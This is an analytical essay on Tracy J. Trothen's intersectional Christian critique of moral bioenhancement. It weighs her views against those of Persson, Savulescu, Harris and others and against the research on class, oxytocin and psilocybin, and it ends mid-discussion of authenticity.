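# Tracy J. Trothen on moral bioenhancement and religious ethics

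## The case for moral bioenhancement, 2008 to 2015

Moral bioenhancement is the use of biomedical means, such as drugs or brain stimulation, to improve a person's moral motives, virtues, reasoning or behaviour. Families, schools and religions have long tried to make people better, and advocates want to do part of this by acting on the brain or the genes. The modern debate dates largely from 2008. The best-known advocates of moral bioenhancement are the philosophers Ingmar Persson of the University of Gothenburg and Julian Savulescu, then of the University of Oxford. They fear that humanity will destroy itself with its technology unless people become morally better, and they doubt that education can achieve this in time.

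Tracy J. Trothen, a professor of ethics at Queen's University in Canada and a minister of the United Church of Canada, answers them from Christian theology. She presents her view in four texts: an article, *Moral Bioenhancement through An Intersectional Theo-Ethical Lens* (2017); a book chapter from the same year; a chapter in the textbook she wrote with Calvin Mercer, *Religion and the Technological Future* (2021); and a 2022 article with Michael Buttrey and Moira McQueen. Her Queen's University profile, *Tracy J. Trothen*, lists ageing, sport, technology and spiritual health among her fields, and her examples include care homes and baseball players.

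### The argument of Persson and Savulescu

Persson and Savulescu made their argument in a 2008 paper on the perils of cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs or other biomedical means to make people cleverer, and expanded it in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). The bioethicist John Harris, their most persistent critic, quotes the paper's five-point summary in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010). They argue that it is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good. Science is putting mass killing within reach of small groups and even single people, and cognitive enhancement would speed science up. A huge population is bound to contain a few people who want to kill on that scale. Nobody yet knows how to improve human morals enough to rule this out. They conclude that, until somebody finds out how, scientific progress is in one respect a change for the worse. The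 argument relies equally on two premises that the summary leaves out, that human moral psychology evolved for small communities and that moral education works too slowly.

The claim about harm drew the most criticism. The 2008 paper's example was the 2007 Virginia Tech shooting, in which one man killed 32 people in a couple of minutes, whereas hardly anyone gets the chance to save 32 lives that fast. Harris thought this was absurd. He pointed to Jasper Schuringa, who in December 2009 threw himself on a man trying to set off a bomb aboard an airliner carrying 290 people, and to vaccination, which takes seconds per child and has saved millions of lives.

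In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) stood by the claim that it is easier to harm people than to help them. They replied that any driver could plough into a crowd on any day, but a rescuer has to find people already in danger and be in a position to help, which is rare. The campaign that eradicated smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, whereas someone who released the virus at the major airports would need far less time and medical knowledge. They also gave a structural reason, comparing a life to a house of cards. A life depends on an indefinite number of conditions, and removing any one of them ends it, but no single act secures them all.

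The structural reason is the better one. The driver example shows only that individuals have more opportunities to kill than to rescue. Harris could accept this and still argue that humanity's survival depends on how well organised defence holds up against attack. The house of cards example addresses that point, because a defender has to block every route to catastrophe, while an attacker needs only one. At the limit, somebody could permanently end all worthwhile life on the planet, which Persson and Savulescu call Ultimate Harm, but nobody could guarantee that such life continues for ever.

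In the middle of the twentieth century, only a few states had the means to cause such a disaster. Persson and Savulescu expect that in this century perhaps millions of people will have them, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism. If one person in ten million were malevolent enough to use such means, a population of eight billion would include 800 such people. A treatment that reformed nine in ten of them would still leave 80. Harris presses this objection and adds a point from the astronomer Martin Rees, that a merely incompetent person could also cause a disaster. Persson and Savulescu concede the point about incompetence. They hold that moral improvement is necessary to remove the danger, and have never said that it is sufficient.

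The evolutionary premise explains why they expect so little from unenhanced people. For nearly all of human history, people lived in groups small enough for everyone to know each other, and their tools affected only their surroundings and the near future. On this hypothesis, moral feeling still fits those conditions. People care much more about kin and acquaintances than about strangers. They discount the distant future, go numb when victims number in the millions, and feel little responsibility for what they fail to do or for their small share in a collective harm.

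In *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, the tenth chapter of *Unfit for the Future*, Persson and Savulescu (2012) use this mismatch to explain why rich democracies do so little about climate change and global poverty. They say that people have long had the means to end a good deal of starvation and disease but have lacked the will to use them.

That makes the book's argument different from the one made in 2008. Very few people would use a virus for terrorism, and a remedy would have to reach them even though they are the least likely to want it. Persson and Savulescu concluded in 2008 that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory. Climate change, by contrast, is caused by ordinary consumers and voters, and a democracy has to win over only a majority of them. A modest moral improvement in most people might therefore do a lot for the climate, even if it did nothing to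 stop a terrorist.

Persson and Savulescu argue that moral education is too slow because its results do not accumulate. A student can learn the mathematics of earlier centuries in a few years, and people can use a calculator without understanding the mathematics. But a good person's moral competence mostly dies with that person, and every generation has to train afresh. They say that moral doctrine has improved, since most people now agree that race and sex are morally irrelevant, but that moral conduct has improved much less. As evidence of how fast people can fall back, they cite the massacres in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s. They conclude that morals have not come near to keeping pace with technology in the 2,500 years since the first great moral teachers.

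This is the weakest of the premises. Moral and technical progress have no common unit, so it is hard to say what it would mean for one to keep pace with the other. Harris argues that education, public disapproval and legislation reduced racism dramatically within a hundred years, which is not slow. Persson and Savulescu suspect that much of this anti-racism is a façade, but they accept that better reasoning may have been the main force behind the decline in violence that the psychologist Steven Pinker describes, and that education may have the largest part to play in future. Slowness is also a problem for their own remedy, since they acknowledge that moral bioenhancement "worthy of the name" is practically impossible at present and may arrive too late to help.

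These premises explain why Persson and Savulescu worry about cognitive enhancement in particular. Cleverer people would do faster science, which would put more dangerous tools into more hands, and being clever does not make a person kinder. Harris took them to want cognitive enhancement put on hold, and objected that waiting would lead to deaths that quicker research on disease might have prevented. Persson and Savulescu denied wanting a halt. They had called progress worse in only one respect, and they wanted some scientific research directed at morals, since the search for moral enhancers depends on science. Harris did have some grounds for his reading, because they also wrote in their 2008 paper that the added risk was unacceptable, and that eliminating it would require cognitive enhancement to be accompanied by a moral enhancement that extends to everyone.

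### Why altruism and a sense of justice

Persson and Savulescu pick altruism and a sense of justice from the traits that might make a person better. They define altruism as empathy, the capacity to imagine what another being feels, combined with sympathetic concern for that being's welfare for its own sake. Psychopaths may have the first without the second. They are skilful manipulators, perhaps because they can imagine other people's states of mind very well, but they have no sympathetic concern. The sense of justice shows itself mainly in tit-for-tat, which involves gratitude for favours and anger at wrongs in proportion to the offence.

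Their test for a core moral disposition is whether it always leads, by itself, to right treatment of the individual it is directed at. Someone who helps a friend ahead of a needier stranger may treat the stranger unfairly, but the kindness to the friend is not in itself wrong. A bias towards the near future fails the test because it also distorts prudence, as when people neglect their own old age, so reducing it counts as moral enhancement only in a wider sense.

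*On the uneasy alliance between moral bioenhancement and utilitarianism* (2021) explains that Persson and Savulescu pair altruism with a sense of justice because altruism favours some people over others. The article takes their sense of justice to be a desire to do what one thinks is just. If so, strengthening it would not correct mistaken ideas of justice, and it would make a sincere bigot more determined. Persson and Savulescu's partial answer is that reasoning should accompany any drug and show people that race or sex is no ground for treating someone worse. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they argue that effective moral bioenhancement presupposes moral reasoning.

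They also chose these dispositions because both seem to have a biological basis. Björn Wallace and colleagues had twins play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Identical twins were strikingly similar in what they offered and what they would accept, but fraternal twins were not. In an experiment by the primatologist Frans de Waal, capuchin monkeys often refused to go on trading tokens for cucumber once a partner was getting grapes for the same task. Persson and Savulescu note that the monkeys objected only when they themselves got the worse deal, which falls short of a full sense of fairness. The twin study is better evidence, but it suggests only that the trait is inherited, which is far from showing that a treatment could adjust it. In 2008 Persson and Savulescu themselves thought such treatment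 possible "only to a very small extent".

### Rival accounts of moral improvement

Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, focuses instead on motives alone. On his definition, a person morally enhances herself if she changes herself in a way that gives good reason to expect her to have better motives, taken as a whole, than she would otherwise have had. He does not promise that she will be more virtuous or act better. Because moral theories disagree about which motives are good, he looks for emotions that would be bad, or would interfere with good motives, on nearly any theory. His examples are a strong aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse to violent aggression. He argues that weakening these "counter-moral emotions" would improve some people in some circumstances. He limits the claim because a judge and a parent need different motives, and more sympathy would hardly improve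 someone already overwhelmed by it.

Harris puts reasoning first. He says that expertise in ethics means being better at knowing the good, not necessarily at doing it. He argues that racial prejudice, unlike a horror of spiders, rests on false beliefs that facts and argument can correct. He also warns that strong aversions are part of any decent moral life. Nobody should want to lose their aversion to someone who tortures the people they love, and he doubts that a drug could reduce prejudice without weakening that aversion too. He therefore relies on upbringing, wide reading, practice in imagining oneself in another's place, and general cognitive enhancement. His worry about losing the freedom to do wrong is separate. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, Douglas (2011) replies that Harris's arguments about prejudice and aversion show only that changing emotions directly is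 sometimes impermissible, though he admits that the risk of changing them for the worse might become a more troubling objection.

James Hughes thinks it is a mistake to consider one trait at a time. In *Moral Enhancement Requires Multiple Virtues* (2014), he argues that every virtue tradition, religious or secular, has had several virtues that temper one another. Trothen lists his four virtues as self-control, niceness (which includes empathy), intelligence and positivity. Michael Hauskeller, as Trothen reads him, would start instead with better knowledge of what doing good means and which actions are good in a particular situation.

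Philosophers still disagree about what counts as moral improvement. The November 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) includes Kantian, Aristotelian and Humean accounts, with no agreed baseline of normal moral functioning from which to measure a gain.

The accounts differ on a short case from Trothen. Someone sees that a woman is in pain, reasons correctly that she needs medical or psychological help, and decides to exploit her vulnerability instead. Persson and Savulescu have a harsher version, in which a traveller guided by reason and self-interest would rob and kill an injured stranger in the wilderness. They would say that the exploiter lacks sympathetic concern, and that a sharper mind would only make him better at exploiting. Douglas's definition covers him because his motives are bad, but the method Douglas proposes might not work on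 him, since a cold, calculating person may have no rage or revulsion to reduce. Harris would have to say either that the man reasoned about the medical facts but not about what he owed her, or that he knew he was doing wrong and did it anyway, in which case better reasoning would not have stopped him. In Hughes's terms, the man has intelligence but lacks niceness.

The case is also awkward for Trothen. She uses it to show that good reasoning does not guarantee good conduct, and soon afterwards says that she finds Hauskeller more persuasive. But the exploiter already knows what would help. His motives are at fault, and motives are what Douglas, Persson and Savulescu want to treat. To support Hauskeller's view, she would need an example of a kind and willing person who does harm by misunderstanding the situation. Trothen seems to have such people in mind when she says that someone with enhanced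 virtues may still lack the insight to see what matters in a complicated context.

### What Trothen grants and what she disputes

Trothen reports the fear of mass destruction without contesting it. She says that war, genocide and abuse leave "much room for moral improvement", and she calls the case for enhancing moral dispositions strong. But for now, and with possible exceptions, she considers moral bioenhancement unwarranted. She prefers better education and possibly spiritual enhancement, the strengthening of a person's spirituality through practices such as prayer and meditation or drugs such as psilocybin.

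The two sides are closer than this suggests, since Persson and Savulescu agree with Trothen that no adequate treatment exists and that education should do more than it does. They disagree with her about whether the search for a treatment is urgent. They argue that education works too slowly, and Trothen does not really answer this. She cites research on teaching empathy to nurses and medical students, but she does not explain why education should now work fast enough when, by their account, it has had 2,500 years. Her more serious objection concerns what a drug should increase. She doubts that people agree enough about what altruism or empathy means, or know enough about how differently others understand such words, for anyone to decide.

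## Trothen's 2017 argument that people need different virtues

Trothen thinks the same trait can make one person better and another worse. Near the end of *Moral Bioenhancement through An Intersectional Theo-Ethical Lens*, she writes, "Not every virtue is a virtue for everyone." She argues from intersectional theology, which starts from the experience of marginalised people and examines how race, gender, class, disability and other differences combine to shape power.

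1. Whether more of a trait would improve someone depends on how much of it that person already has, and on the situation.
2. Power affects both. Privileged people tend to have too much pride and too little empathy, and marginalised people tend to have the opposite problem.
3. A treatment that raised one trait in everybody would therefore improve some people and harm others.
4. Nobody yet knows how to work out who needs what, and the people who create enhancement technologies are generally privileged themselves.

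This is why she prefers education for now. Few people would dispute the first step, since Aristotelians have long placed bravery between cowardice and recklessness. The second step is an empirical claim, and much of the argument depends on it.

### Pride, empathy and self-sacrifice

Theologians have often treated pride as the worst of sins, and most theological writing on enhancement warns against it. Trothen thinks the warning suits the powerful. She draws on the American theologian Valerie Saiving, who published *The Human Situation: A Feminine View* in 1960. According to Religion Dispatches' *A Feminine Complaint Against Theologians* (2010), Saiving objected that Christian thinkers had made pride and the will to power the central human sin, with selfless love as the remedy. She thought women's typical failings were different, including distractability and dependence on others for their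 sense of self, and summed them up as "underdevelopment or negation of the self". Selfless love would make these failings worse, and Trothen objects to giving everybody a drug for altruism for the same reason.

Saiving was writing about women, however, and Trothen's extension of the point to marginalised people in general needs its own evidence. Some readers already find Saiving essentialist, meaning that she treats certain traits as belonging to women as such, and they could make the same complaint about applying the wider claim to the poor or the old. An intersectional theologian has particular reason to be careful here. A rich woman with a disability is privileged in one respect and marginalised in two others, so we cannot tell from her social position whether she has too much pride or too little.

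Trothen's main example for empathy is old age. She says many elderly people need more assertiveness and confidence, and less enhancement of their empathy. They can suffer from low self-esteem and give up their own needs too easily, partly because they fear becoming a burden and being abandoned. Empathy is also the main example in her book chapter, *Moral Bioenhancement from the Margins*. There she allows a "cautious justification" for some moral bioenhancements but asks whose voices the debate leaves out.

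Self-sacrifice is the most persuasive of the three cases. Persson and Savulescu describe altruism as setting aside one's own interests for the sake of others, and a person who endures abuse has usually done too much of that. Trothen partly blames the churches, which she says emphasized a meek Jesus who turned the other cheek at the expense of the Jesus who stood with the oppressed and challenged the authorities.

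Persson and Savulescu have a partial answer, since the sense of justice they want to strengthen includes anger at wrongs. This is close to the "capacity for indignation" that Trothen wants for marginalised people. But a woman who believes she deserves her treatment will not see a wrong to be angry about. She would first need more self-respect, which neither altruism nor a sense of justice supplies.

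### An illustration, and the reply from fitted doses

As an invented example, suppose altruism runs from 0 to 12 and the right level is 5. Ann is at 2 and thinks mostly of herself. Beth is at 8 and wears herself out for other people. A drug then raises everybody by 3, which puts Ann at 5 and Beth at 11. Average altruism has risen from 5 to 8, so a researcher who measured only the average would report a success. But their combined distance from the right level is still 6 points. Each was 3 points away before the drug, and now Ann is at the right level and Beth is 6 points away.

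The result depends on how common Beths are. With nine Anns to every Beth, the same drug would cut the total distance from 30 to 6. Persson and Savulescu believe that nearly everyone is like Ann where distant strangers are concerned. If they are right, a uniform rise would do far more good than harm on this measure. Trothen could reply that the measure should not count everyone equally. She appeals to the preferential option for the poor, the Christian principle that the needs of the most vulnerable come first, and Beth may be more vulnerable than any of the Anns. But the strangers whom nine kinder Anns would help may be more vulnerable still, in which case her principle could count in favour of the drug. Trothen does not address this possibility.

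Ann and Beth also have the same fitting level, so the example shows only that they need different treatments. Trothen's claim that they need different virtues is stronger, because it requires the fitting level to vary. In their textbook chapter *Cognitive Enhancement and Moral Bioenhancement*, Mercer and Trothen (2020) offer two cases. A bully needs someone to challenge him, and a pedestrian in the path of a car may need a violent shove. The shove is a poor example, because the person shoving acts out of concern for the pedestrian. The bully is a better one, because a very accommodating person would handle him badly even if the same trait worked well at home.

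An obvious reply is to fit the dose to the person, an idea Mercer and Trothen attribute to James Hughes. Doctors might one day draw up a neurological and biochemical profile of each person, choose which virtues to strengthen, and adjust the brain chemistry to match. Religions would then judge a treatment person by person instead of having to accept or reject it for everyone. In the illustration, Ann would get 3 points more and Beth 3 points fewer, and both would end up at 5.

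This answers the objection to uniform doses, and Trothen partly accepts it in 2017, when she says that such technologies are possible but a long way off. It leaves open who decides that 5 is the right level. And a daily pill could not adjust for someone who faces the bully in the morning and a sick parent in the afternoon. Trothen also worries that the people who most need a treatment may refuse it. But moral teaching can be as uniform as a drug, since by her own account the churches preached self-sacrifice to people who already had too much of it.

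### Does privilege reduce empathy?

Trothen relies on two publications by overlapping groups of psychologists for the claim that privileged people have less empathy. She attributes one of them to "Dacher Kraus", which combines two people's names. *Social Class as Culture* (2011) is by Michael Kraus, Paul Piff and Dacher Keltner, as her own reference list shows. It is a theoretical review and reports no new experiment.

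The other publication, *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012), does report experiments. It describes seven studies. In one, drivers of higher-status cars were more likely to cut off pedestrians at a San Francisco crossing. In another, 108 adults recruited online played managers negotiating pay with a job applicant. The applicant would accept less money for a two-year contract, but the managers knew that the job would last only six months. Higher-class participants were more likely to lie. The other studies covered behaviour such as taking sweets and cheating to win. Because all seven studies concern unethical behaviour, they support a claim about empathy only indirectly, even if they are all sound.

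Later research has not supported the negotiation study's finding. Batruch, Sommet and Autin (2025), in *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries*, tested 35 published hypotheses on 33,536 people, and about half of them replicated. The table gives their results for the traits that matter most to Trothen. The figures are roughly comparable to correlations, and a positive figure means people of higher social class showed more of the trait.

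| Trait or behaviour | USA | France | Switzerland | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Entitlement | 0.25 | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.17 |
| Compassion | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Lying in the negotiation task | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.12 |

The findings support Trothen's claim about pride fairly well. Higher-class people mostly had more self-esteem and a greater sense of entitlement, though Switzerland and India were partial exceptions. The findings do not support her claim about empathy. Class made almost no difference to compassion, and higher-class people were slightly less willing to lie in every country except Switzerland, where the difference was negligible.

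A much larger body of research gives a similar result. *Social class and prosociality* (2025), a meta-analysis led by Junhui Wu and Shenghua Luan, pooled 471 studies with 2.3 million participants and found that people of higher social class were slightly more helpful and generous. The correlation was 0.065, which accounts for less than half of one per cent of the variation between people. It was stronger for actual giving (0.079) than for good intentions (0.039), and it was close to zero when nobody was watching (0.016). Wu (2025), in *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial*, suggests that the classes may be about equally inclined to help, and that richer people can better afford to do so or may care a little more about their reputation.

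Trothen needed evidence that the privileged feel less, and the large samples do not supply it, although she could fairly point out that giving more is different from feeling more. A related finding has held up better. An earlier experiment suggested that high earners take less from a disadvantaged player in a money game when prompted to empathise. In *Two replications of an investigation on empathy and utilitarian judgement*, Babcock, Li and colleagues (2017) failed to find the effect at the first attempt but found it at the second. So empathy might change how some privileged people behave, even if they do not start with less of it than others.

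The argument from context withstands most of this, because it requires only that people differ in how much empathy they have, for whatever reason. But it loses the link between empathy and social position. If class barely predicts compassion, nobody can use income or status to decide who needs more of it, and Trothen's contrast between the privileged and the marginalised becomes a poor guide to treatment.

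### Oxytocin and the in-group

Trothen discusses oxytocin, a hormone that experimenters usually give as a nasal spray, more than any other drug. She accepts that it increases empathy, cooperation and trust, but she objects that more trust is not always good and that oxytocin increases altruism only towards members of one's own group. It might therefore bind people closer to their kin and worsen conflict with everyone else. One of her two sources for the limit on altruism is a summary by Persson and Savulescu, who had already conceded the point.

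In the best-known experiments on group bias, reported in *Oxytocin Promotes Human Ethnocentrism* (2011), Carsten De Dreu and colleagues gave men either oxytocin or a placebo. The men on oxytocin favoured their own group more and, to a lesser extent, thought worse of outsiders. Trothen's claim that oxytocin never helps strangers goes further than these results. The wider research on oxytocin has also become less secure. In *A Registered Replication Study on Oxytocin and Trust* (2020), Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated a famous trust experiment with several hundred participants and found no effect under the original conditions. If oxytocin does little to anyone, that weakens Persson and Savulescu's case more than Trothen's, because they lose one of their most promising candidates for moral enhancement, while she loses her clearest example of a harmful enhancer.

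In *Unfit for the Future*, Persson and Savulescu respond to group bias by proposing that moral reasoning accompany any drug. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argued that altruism evolved through conflict between groups, so strengthening it might also strengthen hostility to outsiders. Persson and Savulescu (2019) reply in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement* that conflict may have been necessary for altruism to develop without being necessary for it to last. People can choose to imagine what a stranger feels, and doing so vividly tends to produce sympathy. A belief that the stranger is hostile or belongs to a despicable group often stops them, but reflection or social change can weaken such beliefs. A drug might also make hostile reactions harder to provoke. Persson and Savulescu admit that nothing could reasonably make altruism towards strangers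 as strong as altruism towards family and friends.

Trothen later came to doubt this answer. Mercer and Trothen quote their call for reasoning with approval and suggest that many religious people may follow the same path. Two years later, in her part of Trothen, Buttrey and McQueen (2022), in *Faster, Higher, More Moral*, she says that distrust of outsiders is part of a human survival instinct. It is rooted in emotion, and moral reasoning may not influence it enough to make oxytocin more helpful than harmful. She adds that cognitive enhancement might help, but few people may be willing to do the educational and self-reflexive work, by which she means critically examining how one's social position shapes what one values and sees.

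Her first point is reasonable, and Persson and Savulescu's concession about family and friends partly addresses it. Her second point is a problem for both sides. If few people will examine their own prejudices, then the education that Trothen prefers to drugs will not work well either, since it also requires them to do this. And if a drug is safe only for people who have already reasoned their way out of prejudice, Persson and Savulescu would have to wait for the moral education that they consider too slow.

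### Other drugs and brain stimulation

Trothen gives the remaining candidates much less attention. She says that methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, reduces impulsive aggression and sharpens concentration, which might help with moral reasoning. But Mercer and Trothen list methylphenidates among the stimulants that can heighten aggressive impulses, without explaining how the drug can do both. In 2017 Trothen wrote that modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, "may" increase empathy and cooperation. By 2022 she had dropped the "may", although she cited no new study.

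She also says that serotonin increases empathy and the aversion to harming others. Researchers test drugs that act on serotonin, such as Prozac. *What Do We Have to Lose?* cites a study in which such drugs seemed to make people share money more equally with other players in a laboratory game. This is modest evidence of moral improvement, and Beth might well be too generous in that game already.

Brain stimulation can mean electrodes implanted deep in the brain, or magnetic pulses or a weak electric current applied through the skull. Trothen says these methods may increase cooperation, for which she cites a magazine article. She says they may also make the brain more adaptable, so that people learn helpful behaviour more easily. The risks she lists are seizures, headaches and unpredictable changes in thought patterns, which could alter a person's identity. She does not compare how likely these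 risks are with each method, though only implanting electrodes requires surgery.

### Spiritual practices and psilocybin

Trothen suggests that spiritual enhancement may be safer and more effective than oxytocin. Her evidence is a 2013 paper by Laura Saslow and colleagues, *The Social Significance of Spirituality*, which links spirituality to compassion and to altruism towards strangers. Saslow's team counted both empathy and the wish to help without reward as compassion. Across five studies, they found that more spiritual people felt more compassion and were more generous in economic games, while being religious did not consistently predict either.

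If that is right, spirituality has the advantage over oxytocin that Trothen wants, because the compassion associated with it extends to strangers. But Saslow's team compared people who already differed in how spiritual they were. Compassionate people may be drawn to spiritual life, in which case teaching someone to meditate would not make them kinder. The finding is a reason to test spiritual practices as moral enhancers, but it supports little more than Trothen's "possibly."

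Psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, is easier to test because researchers can decide who receives it. In 2017 Trothen called the research "very promising", citing Michael Tennison, who had proposed psilocybin as a moral bioenhancer, and Ron Cole-Turner, who had proposed it as a spiritual one. Roland Griffiths and colleagues (2018) gave 75 healthy volunteers either high or very low doses and encouraged them to meditate and keep up other spiritual practices. Six months later, the high-dose groups reported more gratitude, forgiveness and closeness to others, and people who knew them also noticed improvements. In *Effect of Psilocybin on Empathy and Moral Decision-Making* (2017), Thomas Pokorny and colleagues gave psilocybin to 32 volunteers. It made them feel more strongly for other people, but it did not make them better at recognising what others felt or change their moral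 decisions.

These results are encouraging, though modest. Volunteers can usually tell when they have taken a high dose, and questionnaires about gratitude and forgiveness reveal little about how someone treats a stranger. Psilocybin is also a drug, and taking it to become more compassionate is moral bioenhancement by any ordinary definition. It is hard to see why Trothen considers it possibly warranted but the other drugs unwarranted. Her argument from context applies to it as well. More openness and empathy might do Ann good, but Beth already has trouble refusing anyone, and a course of psilocybin or daily prayer for others could make refusing even harder for her.

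## Trothen's 2017 argument from the image of God: choice and who benefits

A secular feminist could have made most of Trothen's argument about virtues, but the rest of *Moral Bioenhancement through An Intersectional Theo-Ethical Lens* relies on the image of God, or *imago Dei*, the Christian doctrine that God made human beings in God's likeness. Theologians disagree about what that likeness is, and Trothen thinks the answer affects which enhancements people want and whom they want to enhance.

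### Reason, self-determination or relationship

Trothen compares three readings of the image of God. On one, which she associates with Descartes and the Enlightenment, the image lies in reason. This suits those transhumanists (people who hope to use technology to take humanity beyond its present limits) who think a person is essentially a brain. Trothen rejects this reading because it denies full personhood to children and to people with cognitive impairments, although Jesus gave preference to the marginalised. On another reading, the image lies in self-determination. She says this fits North American ideals of extreme independence but neglects community and implies that something is wrong with needing other people.

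Trothen reads the image of God as relationship. The Bible commands people to love God, one another and themselves, and to care for creation. Christians also believe that God is a Trinity, three persons in relation, so people made in God's image should be relational too. She adds that God needs humans to take part in divine work, and that humans need God, each other and the rest of creation. She concludes that interdependence and vulnerability are virtues, and cites the theologian Mary Potter Engel, who defined sin as a "lack of consent to the dependence and fragility of our lives".

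The doctrine of the Trinity does not fully support Trothen's case for interdependence. On the traditional account God lacks nothing, so God can be relational without being dependent or fragile, and many Christians would deny that God needs human help. Interdependence is easier to defend on the grounds that every life relies on others. But if it is true of everyone, it is not itself a virtue, because a person can lack a virtue. The virtue is more sensibly understood as accepting that we rely on others, as Engel's definition of sin implies.

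Trothen draws on John Swinton, a theologian at the University of Aberdeen who writes about dementia, to counter the emphasis on reason. Swinton agrees that memory matters to personhood, but he counts "body memory" as part of memory. Trothen gives the example of people with moderate to severe dementia, who have lost most of their memories but often still respond to the rosary or to hymns. In Eternity News' *Encountering God without memory*, Swinton describes people with advanced dementia who seem unaware of their surroundings until someone plays worship music. Collicutt (2022), in *Dementia, God and Human Identity*, also argues that an embodied account of thinking helps explain dementia and fits a Christian understanding of it.

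These examples suggest that more of a person survives than a memory test would detect, but they do not show that a person's worth is independent of what survives. Body memory is still an ability, and someone who no longer responds to hymns may have lost it too. Trothen therefore also needs her claim that people have intrinsic value.

Swinton's view is also less relational than hers. In *Deterritorializing Dementia*, a review essay on Swinton's 2012 book, de Lange writes that Swinton thinks dementia is as much relational and social as neurological, but warns against the moral implications of a radically relational approach. Swinton relies instead on the belief that God keeps people in memory. His warning is understandable, because if human relationships made someone a person, a care-home resident whom nobody visited would be less of a person.

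### A different test from therapy

Many ethicists accept treatments that restore normal functioning but object to those that go further. Trothen thinks "normal" is too unclear to support this distinction. Professional baseball players, for example, have sharper eyesight than the general population, so it is hard to say whether 20/20 vision should be the norm for them.

Moral traits raise the same difficulty. Carter (2016), in *Could Moral Enhancement Interventions be Medically Indicated?*, argues that increasing someone's empathy could count as therapy if the lack of it is pathological. On this approach, whoever defines the disorder also decides what counts as therapy. Carter considers psychopathy and an invented "Moral Deficiency Disorder", and acknowledges that new treatments could broaden the diagnostic criteria.

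Trothen asks instead when a technology would make people stop bearing God's image. She answers that this happens when they stop valuing the interdependence of life and refuse to use their creative abilities to improve relationships, particularly for the good of the marginalised. Sharper eyesight would pass this test, but a drug that made someone cleverer and indifferent to other people would not, even if a doctor prescribed it as a treatment.

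The test does not count against moral bioenhancement as such. Suppose a pill made a self-satisfied executive realise how much he relies on cleaners and drivers, and treat them better. On Trothen's reading, the pill would help him live up to the image of God.

Taken literally, though, the test also excludes people she wants to include. Someone with advanced dementia, for example, may be unable to value interdependence. Trothen says elsewhere that the image gives every person "unearned dignity", so she probably means that everyone has the dignity, but only people who can care for others have the responsibility. The test would then apply to the people who make and use a technology, not to patients.

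### Compulsory enhancement of children

Trothen points out that people who lack empathy have little reason to want more of it, unless it serves their other interests. The people most likely to volunteer for enhancement already have a lot of empathy, and some of them neglect themselves for other people.

Persson and Savulescu would make moral bioenhancement compulsory. Citing their 2008 paper, Trothen reports that they would give satisfactory enhancers to all children, much as Western countries vaccinate children and add fluoride to tap water. In *Unfit for the Future*, Persson and Savulescu say only that "some children" should undergo moral bioenhancement. They compare it to moral education, which children also receive without consenting, and they want to start early because a character is easier to influence while it is still developing. They would bring the less moral up to the level of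 the most moral, which partly answers Trothen's objection to treating everyone alike.

But somebody would have to pick out the less moral children. In *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow warns that if scientists could reliably identify some people as morally better because of their biology, those people would seem to have a claim to more political influence. Even a bogus version of such a science could help authoritarians justify their rule.

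The comparison with fluoride is weak, because fluoride protects the teeth of the person who drinks it. Vaccination is closer, since it also protects other people, but the vaccinated child usually benefits too. Persson and Savulescu suggest that moral treatment might also benefit the child, who might otherwise have become a criminal and gone to prison. They think treated children are unlikely to regret it later, but a lack of regret is poor evidence that the treatment was right, because the treatment would have shaped the values by which they judge it. An ordinary upbringing also shapes those values, but unlike a drug, it lets the child argue back.

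Persson and Savulescu also claim that compulsory enhancement would make people freer. According to Trothen, they argue that a more altruistic and just world would increase everyone's moral agency. In the book they add that enhancement would help people overcome urges that stop them from doing what they think is right. This second reason is plausible for someone who hates losing his temper, but much less so for a contented egoist, who has no such struggle and is the person for whom compulsion seems necessary.

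### The freedom to fall

Harris takes his objection from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that goodness has to be a choice, and that there is no virtue in doing what one must. He says he would not sacrifice freedom for survival, though he admits he might lack the courage when the time came.

Persson and Savulescu reply that enhanced people would act for the same reasons as the most moral people do now. A good person may find it psychologically impossible to do something she thinks is wrong, but she is no less free than someone who sometimes does such things.

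In the book they add a thought experiment based on the work of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A mechanism in your brain would force you to decide rightly if you were about to decide wrongly. You decide rightly for your own reasons, so it never operates. You could not have decided wrongly, yet you seem to deserve as much praise as anyone else. This is a good argument against Harris's claim that virtue requires the freedom to do otherwise. It is less relevant to drugs than the comparison with naturally good people, because Frankfurt's mechanism stays idle, while a drug would help to produce the decision.

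The philosopher Jonathan Pugh, in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, says that Harris often seems inconsistent about why the freedom to fall matters. He also notes that an intervention could stop people from acting on immoral motives without changing those motives, in which case it would not be a moral enhancement by Douglas's definition.

Harris and his opponents later argued about the God Machine, an imaginary computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents decisions to commit atrocities. Persson and Savulescu argue that it would leave people extensive freedom, and that preventing harm to victims justifies its restrictions. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) asks whether anything can properly be called moral enhancement if it makes it impossible for people to choose to try to be good.

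Trothen agrees with parts of both positions. She says Harris makes an important case. Social norms already limit people's freedom, but she does not think this justifies limiting it further. She is closer to Persson and Savulescu on the effects of the treatments. She expects most moral bioenhancements to strengthen people's dispositions while leaving them able to make moral mistakes and learn from them. Brain stimulation is a possible exception, because its effects are unpredictable.

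### Being oneself

Trothen also asks whether people would still make authentic choices after enhancement, meaning choices that fit their own values and identity. Hughes thinks they might make more of them, because some people have neurological limitations that prevent them from living up to their own moral aspirations. A treatment that removed those limitations could bring them closer to their true selves.

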